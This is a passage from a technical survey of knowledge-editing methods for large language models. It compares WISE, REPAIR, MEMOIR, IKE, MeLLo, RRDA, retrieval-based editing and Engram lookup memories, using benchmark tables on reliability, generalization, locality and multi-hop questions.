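With the standard settings, k = 2 and ρ = 0.2, each shard can change about 9 million entries. The two masks share ρ² = 4% of the matrix, or 1.8 million entries, so most of the entries that one shard changes are left unchanged by the other.

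WISE then merges the copies into one side memory with TIES, an existing method for combining trained models. TIES discards small changes, chooses the sign with the larger total for each entry, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose two shards have changed four entries as follows, and no change is small enough to discard.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
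| First shard | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Second shard | 0 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Plain average | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.15 |
| TIES | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

A plain average halves every change that only one shard made, while TIES preserves it. In a test with 100 edits, reliability was 0.85 with TIES and 0.63 with a plain average. But TIES discards the first shard's change at the fourth entry, so merging can still damage an edit.

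Wang, Li and colleagues found that, with five shards, reliability after 1,000 edits was 0.73 when the masks overlapped and 0.64 when they did not. They suggest that the shared entries act as anchors that keep the shards compatible, though the experiment shows only that overlap helped.

A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several side memories and uses the one with the highest activation score. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right memory only about 60% of the time. Training each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of older edits raised this to nearly 88%, but the developer must store those edits.

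Even when every query reached the right memory, WISE-Retrieve had a reliability of only 0.75 and a generalization of 0.70 at 3,000 edits. About a quarter of the edits therefore failed for reasons other than routing, which qualifies the claim by Fang and colleagues that the decline of WISE and GRACE is "fundamentally a routing problem".

The wrong answers also suggest that the queries reached a side memory in which edits had interfered with one another. When asked which company built the USS Leedstown, the edited model answered "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of "Lockheed Shipbuilding". When asked about a language that an edit had set to Persian, it answered "Dutchian". The unedited model would be unlikely to invent such words.

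### What the results show about the triangle

The table gives reliability, generalization and locality on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B. FT-EWC is fine-tuning that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier edits. All the methods apply their edits one at a time except MEMIT, which receives them in one batch here.

| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.62 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.00 |
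| FT-EWC | 0.96 / 0.95 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.76 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.69 / 0.08 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.84 / 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.72 / 0.97 | 0.76 / 0.68 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.99 / 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.08 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 / 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.81 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 1.00 |

FT-EWC and GRACE fit the triangle well, since each is strong on two measures and very weak on the third. ROME fits it less well, because after 1,000 edits it is very weak on all three. WISE is the only method in the table that stays above 0.7 on all three measures throughout, which is enough to refute a strict claim that no method can do well on all three.

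SERAC was arguably already a counterexample to the triangle, since it scored above 98% on all three measures in Yao and colleagues' tests and stayed stable in sequential editing. Wang, Li and colleagues ran DEFER, a simplified version of SERAC, but not SERAC itself, so the triangle is a pattern among the methods they tested.

WISE only partly resolves the tension. Its reliability fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.77 after 1,000, below GRACE's 0.93. Its locality score was perfect partly because the unrelated questions in ZsRE tests are easy.

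*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) later provided a proof for a narrower case. It shows that if a model stores its facts in superposition, weight editing can't be both perfectly local and perfectly general beyond a certain number of edits, which grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. The proof requires the weight change for one fact to have no effect on any other. A router can achieve this by switching the change off, but the edits inside a side memory still share its weights. Yu, Qiu and colleagues write that, as a result, fixed-size memories in general may keep unrelated knowledge safe while new edits increasingly fail to carry over to rewordings.

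Storing edits in weights had a clearer advantage for longer text. In one test, each edit gave LLaMA-2-7B the correct version of a false sentence from a biography that GPT-3 had written. After 600 edits, perplexity on the corrected sentences was 3.12 with WISE and 9.34 with GRACE. In another test, each edit gave GPT-J a short machine-written paragraph about a recent subject, and the model passed if it then assigned a high probability to Wikipedia's text on that subject. After 75 edits, GPT-J passed 37% of the time with WISE and 28% with GRACE, compared with 21% before editing.

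### REPAIR: when the scores run together

WISE's router works only if there is a gap between the scores of edited and unrelated queries. In the original tests, nearly all unrelated ZsRE questions scored below 10, and rewordings of edited questions scored high enough to reach the side memory. *REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap closes as edits accumulate. After 1,550 WikiBigEdit edits to LLaMA-3, the scores of edited questions, rewordings and unrelated questions overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

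REPAIR keeps WISE's side memories, activation score and margin loss, and makes three changes to how the memories learn:

- It groups similar edits into batches and trains their internal representations to resemble that of the first edit in the batch. Edits that remain too different move to another batch.
- After each round of editing, it measures how often each side memory fails. If the failure rate is too high, it deletes the worst memory and trains a new one on the failed edits.
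- When it merges shards, it gives more weight to those with a lower training loss. With losses of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, the weights might be 0.69 and 0.31.

The first change could lead the model to confuse similar questions that need different answers, such as those about the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, because it makes their representations more alike. In an ablation on Qwen2.5, grouping similar edits raised locality from 29.4% to 42.5% but cut edit success from 43.5% to 23.1%. The second change may lose edits that worked, because a deleted memory may contain some and the description mentions retraining only on the failures.

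After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B, REPAIR scored 0.68 for reliability, 0.65 for generalization and 0.89 for locality, compared with 0.45, 0.44 and 0.51 for WISE. But other researchers got far better results from WISE on the same model. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) measured perfect locality for WISE in *MEMOIR*, a paper on their own system, even though they cut WISE's training from 70 steps per edit to 30. The table shows WISE's scores after 1,000 ZsRE edits in three papers.

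| Base model | Tested by | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Fang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Wang, Wang and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fang and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang, Wang and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

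Two of the three papers reported almost no loss of locality on LLaMA-3-8B, so the overlap that REPAIR is meant to fix does not always occur. It seems to depend on the base model and the settings. Locality on Qwen2.5-7B was low in both papers, which suggests that the overlap does occur on that model. However, REPAIR did not fix it, since its locality there was 0.67, slightly below WISE's.

The scores REPAIR reports for GRACE and DEFER on LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 edits are identical to those in the WISE paper for LLaMA-2-7B. Some of the rows may therefore come from the older model, which also weakens the comparison.

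REPAIR is also slower than WISE, making 0.8 to 0.9 edits a minute in long runs compared with about 1.8. After 100 edits, the base model's accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell from 65.9% to 63.3%.

### MEMOIR: a mask for every edit

MEMOIR (Model Editing with Minimal Overwrite and Informed Retention) replaces WISE's single score with a record of which parts of the memory each edit used. Its memory is a second matrix W_m, the same shape as the layer's own matrix W₀ but filled with zeros at the start. The layer adds the two outputs:

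output = W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a)

The mask m is a list of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of a multiplies one column of W_m, so a zero in the mask removes that column's contribution to the output. Training on an edit then changes only the columns whose mask entry is 1. In LLaMA-3-8B, W_m has 14,336 columns and each mask selects 4,096 of them.

To build the mask for a prompt, MEMOIR

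1. averages the activations a over all the prompt's tokens,
2. subtracts the average for 100 unrelated prompts, so that features common to every prompt don't dominate,
3. selects the 4,096 features with the largest values,
4. maps each selected feature to a column through a random permutation that is the same for all prompts.

The third step makes the mask useful for routing, because a rewording tends to produce similar activations and so select many of the same features. The permutation moves the edits to columns whose inputs are usually weaker. Without it, the edits would all write to the columns that receive the strongest inputs, where a small change in the weights has a large effect on other edits. The permutation does not change how many columns two masks share, since it moves both in the same way.

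An ablation on LLaMA-3-8B with 1,000 edits supports this account:

| How the columns are selected | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest features, then permutation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Largest features only | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Fixed random mask for each exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| New random columns each time | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Removing the permutation weakens the edits but leaves locality unchanged. With a random mask tied to the exact prompt, the model gives the edited answer to the original question but not to rewordings of it, much as with GRACE.

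### Mask overlap as the router

MEMOIR stores the mask of every edit. When a query arrives, it computes the query's mask m, finds the stored mask m* that shares the most columns with it, and divides the number of shared columns by the size of a mask. If this overlap is at least τ, the layer uses the edit's mask:

output = W₀a + W_m(m* ⊙ a) if overlap(m, m*) ≥ τ

output = W₀a otherwise

Suppose there are 12 features, masks of four columns and a threshold of 0.4, and the permutation sends features 1, 3, 4 and 8 to columns 7, 2, 9 and 5 respectively.

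- The Burnham edit has its largest values at features 1, 3, 4 and 8, so its mask is columns 2, 5, 7 and 9.
- "Who is the UK PM?" selects features 1, 3, 4 and 6. If feature 6 goes to column 10, the mask is 2, 7, 9 and 10. It shares three of its four columns with the edit, an overlap of 0.75, so the memory switches on.
- "Why is the sky blue?" shares only column 5 with the edit. The overlap is 0.25, so the memory stays off.

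For the rewording, MEMOIR uses columns 2, 5, 7 and 9 instead of the query's own columns. This restores column 5, which holds part of the Burnham edit, and switches off column 10, which may hold part of another edit. When each query used its own mask without the matching step, generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.77. Locality fell from 1.00 to 0.68 because the memory was then on for every query.

A question about the deputy prime minister might also share three columns with the edit, so the overlap alone would not distinguish it from a rewording of the edit.

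The threshold for LLaMA-3-8B is 0.4. Two unrelated random masks would overlap by 4,096/14,336, or about 0.29, so the threshold is only moderately above chance. LLaMA-2-7B has 11,008 columns, which raises the chance overlap to 0.37, and its threshold is 0.46. MEMOIR's threshold, unlike WISE's, doesn't change when the developer adds a weak edit.

### Up to 15,000 edits

After 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, MEMOIR scored 0.97, 0.90 and 1.00, compared with 0.77, 0.72 and 1.00 for WISE. This is much stronger evidence against the impossible triangle than WISE's result, at least on questions as easy to separate as ZsRE's. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues then applied up to 15,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, using nearly all the ZsRE questions available to them.

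| Method | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.84 / 0.77 / 0.56 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.01 or less |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.31 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

WISE loses reliability in this test but no locality. The cause is more likely to be that edits overwrite one another or no longer activate strongly enough than that the threshold falls. If the falling threshold were the main problem, more unrelated questions would reach the side memory and some of their answers would change.

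MEMOIR's edits overlap too. Each edit trains 29% of the columns, so the average column has been trained by about 286 edits after 1,000, and by about 4,300 after 15,000. The masks reduce interference between edits but don't isolate them. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 edits was still close to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for AlphaEdit.

The matrix W_m has about 59 million entries, however many edits it holds. Only the stored masks take more space as edits are added. At one bit per column, they need about 1.8 KB per edit, or 27 MB for 15,000 edits. This is far more compact than HoReN's memory. However, MEMOIR cannot cleanly undo a single edit. A developer can delete the edit's mask, but the edit's changes remain in columns that other edits use. WISE has the same difficulty because of merging, so a developer can discard the whole side memory but can't remove a single fact from it.

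Questions that require a further inference from an edited fact remain difficult. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested such questions on LLaMA-3-8B using RippleEdits. For example, one edit changed the country associated with the Academy Award for Best Picture to the Wassoulou Empire, a former state in West Africa, and the follow-up question was about the continent. MEMOIR answered 27% of such questions correctly after ten edits and 20% after 100, although its reliability was 1.00 and 0.98. WISE answered 2% and 10% correctly. After 100 edits, AlphaEdit was slightly better than MEMOIR, at 22%.

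It is unclear from the scores whether the memory stayed off for the follow-up questions or switched on and gave the wrong answer. In this example, the two prompts share most of their words, so their masks probably overlap enough to activate the edit. But the memory was trained to produce "Wassoulou Empire", and nothing in that training teaches it to produce "Africa".

The same test included questions about other facts related to the edited subject, such as which award the Best Picture prize had itself won. After 100 edits, MEMOIR gave the expected answer to 59% of these questions, whereas its locality on ZsRE was perfect. The researchers give no score for the unedited model, so some of the errors may have been present before editing, but the rest would be changes to facts that the edits should not have affected.

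## Edits stored as text and placed in the prompt

With MEMOIR, a model could give an edited answer but in most cases could not draw a further conclusion from it. If a system instead stores each edit as a sentence and adds it to the prompt, the base model can combine the new fact with its existing knowledge, acting as its own override module. T5-large performed poorly in this role in SERAC's ablation, so the approach depends on how well a model uses the text in its prompt.

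### IKE: examples of when to apply an edit

IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing) relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put up to 32 examples before the edit and the user's query. Each example contains a new fact, a prompt and the right continuation, and there are three kinds:

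- A copy example repeats the new fact's own wording and gives the new answer.
- An update example words the prompt differently and gives the new answer.
- A retain example asks about something else and gives the original answer.

For the invented fact that Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz, the update example completes "Sylvano Bussotti performs" with "jazz". The retain example is about the violinist Fritz Kreisler and keeps the original answer about him. A full prompt has four copy, twelve update and sixteen retain examples. IKE selects them from a training set based on how closely their facts resemble the edit.

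IKE has no separate router in these tests. The edit is in the prompt for every query, including unrelated ones, so the base model has to learn from the retain examples when to ignore it.

The table gives results on CounterFact, where neighbouring questions are about other subjects that share the old answer. For example, if an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, a neighbouring question is about Montesquieu's mother tongue. A model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so it doesn't have to write the answer out.

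| Method | Base model | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact alone | GPT-J | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| IKE | GPT-J | 100% | 95.2% | 77.0% |
| IKE without update examples | GPT-J | 100% | 73.8% | 83.4% |
| IKE without retain examples | GPT-J | 100% | 99.8% | 11.5% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 100% | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| New fact alone | OPT-175B | 99.6% | 94.1% | 32.3% |
| IKE | OPT-175B | 100% | 98.8% | 85.1% |

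Unedited GPT-J passed on 83.2% of the neighbours, so adding only the new fact to the prompt lowered the score a lot. Without retain examples, IKE scored even lower than the new fact alone, probably because repeating the new answer is correct in every remaining example. The examples also have to be relevant. When Zheng and colleagues picked them at random, the score on neighbours fell from 77.0% to 45.0%.

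Storing edits as text can also preserve older facts. In another test, the researchers added dated facts one after another, such as the US presidents of 2010, 2017 and 2021, and then asked about the oldest. With IKE, the model kept 88% of the probability it had first given to the right answer, compared with 0.08% for ROME. The test was easy for IKE because the old fact was still in its prompt, but a memory of dated sentences would help with questions such as who was prime minister in 2025.

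*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) adapts IKE to models that take images. Its system, VICE, adds a written summary of the image to each example and uses a router to decide whether the retrieved edit applies. In principle, this could distinguish two identically worded questions about different scans.

### A question that never mentions the edited fact

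Suppose the memory holds an invented edit, "Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada", and a user asks for the capital of the country that Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen of. The answer should now be Ottawa, but the question mentions neither Kushner nor Canada. A router that compares the whole question with the edit may therefore fail to match them, in which case the base model will answer "Washington, D.C." If the router does find the edit, a system that swaps only the final answer will probably return "Canada" instead of its capital.

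This is a multi-hop question because answering it takes a chain of facts, where each answer is the subject of the next. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark built from chains of two to four facts. One part, MQuAKE-CF, uses invented edits, and the other, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata, mostly new officeholders.

Weight editors did very badly on MQuAKE-CF. After MEMIT had edited GPT-J, the model recalled 96.2% of the edited facts when asked directly but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% of them correctly, judged by the old facts. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its score only to 11.8%.

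### MeLLo: checking each step against the memory

MeLLo (Memory-based Editing for Large Language Models), which Zhong and colleagues introduced in the same paper, looks for edits at every step of the chain. It stores the edits as sentences and repeats the following procedure:

1. The base model writes the next subquestion.
2. It answers the subquestion from its own knowledge.
3. A retriever finds the stored edit whose embedding is closest to the subquestion's.
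4. The base model judges whether that edit contradicts its answer. If so, it adopts the edit's answer instead.

Four worked examples in the prompt demonstrate the procedure, and no component needs training for the edits. The paper works through the Ivanka Trump question like this:

| Subquestion | Model's own answer | Closest edit in memory | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron. | Jared Kushner |
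| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada. | Canada |
| What is the capital city of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital city of the United States is Seattle. | Ottawa |

The edit is easy to find at the second step because the subquestion names Kushner. The base model then supplies the capital of Canada, a fact that no edit contains.

The Seattle edit, also invented, shows how an error could spread. If MeLLo had missed the Canada edit, the next subquestion would have been about the capital of the United States. The retriever would have found the Seattle edit, and MeLLo would have answered "Seattle", which is wrong both before and after the edits.

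MeLLo's retriever has no similarity threshold, so it always returns an edit, even one unrelated to the question. Whether the edit is applied therefore depends largely on the contradiction check, which the base model performs.

The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions. The columns show how many questions had their edits in memory at once. Each MQuAKE-CF question comes with one to four edits and each MQuAKE-T question with one.

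| Method | Base model | MQuAKE-CF, 1 | MQuAKE-CF, 3,000 | MQuAKE-T, 1 | MQuAKE-T, 1,868 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| MeLLo | GPT-J | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| MeLLo | Vicuna-7B | 38.7% | 10.0% | 84.4% | 51.3% |
| MeLLo | GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

MeLLo beat the weight-editing methods in every setting tested, but it was much less accurate on MQuAKE-CF when its memory held the edits for all 3,000 questions. With GPT-3.5 and this full memory, the retriever found every edit a question needed in only 59.7% of cases, compared with 88.1% when the memory held one question's edits.

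MeLLo answered only 30.9% of the questions, so it failed on at least 29% of all questions even though its retriever had found all the right edits. In those cases the base model must have split the question badly, misjudged a contradiction or lacked one of the other facts. SERAC and HoReN, by contrast, failed mostly because they did not find the edit.

These scores are somewhat inflated because each question is asked in three wordings, and one right answer is enough for it to count as solved. A model can also reach the right answer through wrong intermediate steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right.

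*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 reference answers in the MQuAKE benchmark became wrong when all the edits were in memory, because an edit meant for one question changed the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the benchmark in September 2024, so older scores are hard to compare with newer ones. Their paper still gives MeLLo's accuracy as 73.1% when retrieval succeeds, but the current results imply at most 59%. The higher number may predate the correction.

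Later systems keep the step-by-step approach. *LLM-Based Multi-Hop Question Answering with Knowledge Graph Integration in Evolving Environments* (2024) adds a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. CHECK, from *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), turns the question into a chain of relations and tests whether the chain makes sense before answering, so it could reject a chain that asks for a person's capital city. CHECK's accuracy still falls as questions need more steps or more edits.

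*MQA-KEAL* (2024) applies the approach to Arabic, using a human-checked translation of MQuAKE and new questions about the Arabian Peninsula. The method cannot recover from an error in an intermediate step, and it performs much worse when the base model is poor at splitting questions. That could be a particular problem in languages the model has seen less of.

An edit in one language may also have to apply to questions in another. To match an Arabic question to an English edit, the retriever needs embeddings that work across languages. If it finds the edit, stored text should have an advantage over a stored vector, because a multilingual model can use an English sentence to answer in Arabic, while GRACE trains its vector to produce one particular string. The edits and questions in *MQA-KEAL* are both in Arabic, so it doesn't test this.

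### RRDA: one adapter for routed prompts and another for the rest

RRDA (Relevance-Routed Dual Adapters) combines text with low-rank adapters. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, argue that applying an edit and holding it back are different tasks that need different modules. RRDA's router picks one stored record or none:

- If it picks a record, RRDA adds the text to the prompt and switches on the edit adapter, which favours new answers.
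- If it picks none, RRDA adds no text and switches on the locality adapter, which favours original answers.

All edits share these two rank-8 adapters. The text supplies the facts, and the adapters change how likely the model is to give the new answer rather than the old one.

Write s(y) for the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens of an answer y. The locality adapter's loss for an unrelated prompt is

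L = log(1 + exp(m − s(old) + s(new)))

where m is a margin. With an invented margin of 1, take the question "Who was UK prime minister in 2025?" If the score is −0.5 for Starmer and −2.5 for Burnham, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 3.05. The edit adapter's loss swaps the roles of old and new and adds the usual loss for producing the new answer.

Zhang and Huang tested 1,000 edits from each of three benchmarks. The table gives overall accuracy and then locality for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

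| Setting | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.41 / 0.88 | 0.44 / 0.82 | 0.29 / 0.66 |
| Adapters only | 0.43 / 0.92 | 0.49 / 0.94 | 0.53 / 0.85 |
| Text only | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.92 / 0.96 |
| Full RRDA | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.99 / 0.98 |

Text alone accounts for most of the gain, raising overall accuracy on MQuAKE-CF from 0.29 to 0.92. But it lowers locality on ZsRE from 0.82 to 0.76, because many of the unrelated questions there are about the edited subject and the router sometimes retrieves the edit for them.

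The full system reaches 0.88, but it doesn't seem to repair those mistakes. When the router wrongly picks a record, RRDA uses the edit adapter, which alone leaves locality at 0.76. The improvement must therefore come almost entirely from prompts for which the router correctly picked no record, where the locality adapter corrects some of the base model's errors.

This is possible because locality is defined unusually here, as the share of unrelated prompts on which the model prefers the protected answer to the new one, so even the unedited model can score below 1. Under the usual definition, a corrected answer would count as a change. RRDA also gives up a guarantee that SERAC and GRACE offer. Because an adapter is on for every query, an unrelated question, such as one about the colour of the sky, no longer goes to the unmodified base model. Zhang and Huang report no tests of whether this harms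 the model's general abilities.

RRDA's MQuAKE-CF scores aren't comparable with MeLLo's. RRDA stores all the edits for a question in one record, so the router only has to find that record, and the model then chooses between two given answers. MeLLo has to find each edit separately and write the answer itself.

### No relevance rule works best everywhere

Zhang and Huang also compared several routers. The simplest retrieves an edit whenever the query contains the edited subject. Another is a small neural network that compares the words in the query and the edit, and a third compares embeddings.

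On CounterFact, the word-comparing network left 98.5% of unrelated prompts alone, compared with 49% for the embedding router. Those prompts ask the same thing about another subject, so their meaning is close to the edit's. On ZsRE, matching the subject failed on every unrelated prompt in the test because they all mentioned the edit's subject, while the embedding router left 90% of them alone. On MQuAKE-CF, whose multi-hop questions share few words with the edits, the embedding router was right every time, compared with 63% and 78% for the other two routers tested.

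After an edit that makes Burnham prime minister of the UK, users might ask who is prime minister of Canada, what the capital of the UK is, and where Keir Starmer's successor went to school. These questions resemble those in the three benchmarks, respectively. A developer has to choose one router for all users, but Zhang and Huang chose RRDA's router separately for each benchmark. They suggest combining an embedding search with a trained component that decides when to retrieve nothing.

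### From one edit to 2,048

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, measured how text-based editing holds up as the number of edits grows. Their in-context editor puts all the edits into the prompt, and their context retriever adds only the four closest to the query. They compared both with MEMIT and with a single LoRA adapter on GPT-J and GPT2-XL, two old models. The table gives accuracy for GPT-J with 1, 64 and 2,048 simultaneous edits. (In MQuAKE, the numbers count test cases, which can contain several edits.)

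| Editor | ZsRE | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| In-context | 0.70 / 0.77 / 0.50 | 0.38 / 0.17 / 0.07 |
| Context retriever | 0.70 / 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.16 / 0.11 |
| LoRA | 0.76 / 0.76 / 0.69 | 0.15 / 0.13 / 0.22 |
| MEMIT | 0.73 / 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.12 |

The in-context editor fails when the edits no longer fit in the prompt. Current models accept far longer prompts, so they would reach this limit only with many more edits. Retrieval avoids the limit on ZsRE, but performance still declines on MQuAKE, where the retriever searches once with the whole question instead of once per step as in MeLLo.

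LoRA had the best MQuAKE score at 2,048 edits, but by then it had badly damaged the model. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, had fallen from 0.68 to 0.47. Accuracy was 0.66 with the context retriever and 0.67 with MEMIT. The retriever has no threshold, so it adds four edits even to unrelated passages.

The scoring method also affects how editors rank. Pohl and colleagues tested editors on CounterFact with 16 edits. When they compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, MEMIT came first with 0.87, and both text editors scored about 0.80. When GPT-J had to write an answer, MEMIT scored 0.46 and the text editors about 0.51. The tests of IKE and RRDA compare probabilities, so their scores don't show that a user would see the new answer.

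### Plain retrieval as an editor

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) already adds relevant text to prompts. In *WikiBigEdit* (2025), it far outperformed specialised editors, though each answer took more computation. Ren and colleagues compared a simple retrieval system with weight editors on single facts and more complex events, including sequential edits and questions that require reasoning. Retrieval did better than every weight editor in every condition. This is strong evidence against weight editing, but it doesn't show whether retrieval would beat HoReN or MEMOIR.

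Some researchers don't count this as editing, though the label matters little to a user who only wants a correct answer. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026), a paper on weight editing, classes systems that query an external store as augmentation because the parameters stay the same.

A retrieval system can also turn its documents into weights. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang (2025) tested systems that encode retrieved text in a LoRA adapter. The adapters did not consistently beat ordinary text, but they made the model more faithful to the retrieved facts when those facts conflicted with its own knowledge. Using both the adapters and the text worked best, which agrees with RRDA's results.

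### Models that ignore the text or overuse it

One objection to all these systems is that the base model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or may apply the edit to unrelated questions.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found both problems in newer models. The table gives their CounterFact results for Llama-3.2-3B, again measured by comparing probabilities.

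| Method | Edited prompts | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New fact alone | 55.3% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| IKE | 78.0% | 68.0% | 52.0% |
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

DR-IKE, from *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025), trains a retriever to choose IKE's retain examples. Wang, Jiang and colleagues point out that its training rewards only successful edits, so the retriever learns to discard the examples that protect other facts. Their own system, MO-IKE, chooses all three kinds of example and uses the reward

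r = 1[edit succeeds] − λ₁ · 1[rewording fails] − λ₂ · 1[neighbour changes]

where each bracketed term counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. This helped on all three measures, but the model still got about four in ten neighbours wrong. The researchers attribute this to the limits of in-context learning.

How often models ignore an edit varies widely between tests. With text alone, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the new answer on 98.5% of the edited CounterFact prompts in Zhang and Huang's experiments. Their stored record is the edited prompt followed by the new answer, so the model can copy the answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that IKE succeeded on only 0–1% of 1,000 edits with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B when the models had to write the answer. This low rate is probably due largely to the set-up, because GPT-J, a much older model, wrote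 the right answer to 66% of ZsRE questions with 16 edits in its prompt.

A more consistent problem is that models overuse the edits, letting them change answers to unrelated questions. When *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested IKE on Llama-2-7B, reliability on ZsRE was above 0.99 but locality was only 0.64. Larger models may do better, since IKE's score on neighbouring prompts rose from 72% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 85% with OPT-175B.

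A good router prevents much of the overuse by keeping the edit out of unrelated prompts. On CounterFact, where RRDA's router added no edits to nearly all unrelated prompts, using text without adapters lowered Llama's locality by only about 0.001.

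## EngramEdit: updating a lookup memory built into the model

The systems described so far add an edit memory to a finished model. Some models from 2026 already contain a huge lookup memory, which returns stored vectors for short sequences of words. A developer can therefore try to correct a fact by changing what the lookup returns, without changing the rest of the network, called the backbone.

### Vectors for the last few tokens

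Researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University introduced one such design, Engram, in January 2026. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that an ordinary transformer may need six layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person. A lookup table could supply this information in a single step.

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. At each token, Engram looks up the n-grams that end there. If every word is one token, the two- and three-token sequences that end at "UK" in "the prime minister of the UK" are "the UK" and "of the UK". Engram then

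1. converts each n-gram into several row numbers with a fixed formula, called a hash,
2. fetches the vectors in those rows and joins them into one long vector e,
3. computes a gate α between 0 and 1,
4. adds the gated result to the hidden state h.

The last two steps are

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

new h = h + α W_V e

where W_K and W_V are trained matrices, d is the length of h, norm rescales a vector to a standard size and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The full design also blends in results from a few preceding tokens.) The table returns the same vector for an n-gram in every context, and the hash sometimes assigns two n-grams to the same row. The gate can shut out a vector that doesn't fit the context.

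Cheng and colleagues call this conditional memory because each token uses only a few rows of a very large table. The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory before the model needs them. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed their test models by less than 3%.

To find out what the memory contributes, they switched off its output in a trained model. Scores on factual benchmarks fell to 29–44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93% of theirs. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, found the same pattern in much smaller models, though the effect was about a tenth as large.

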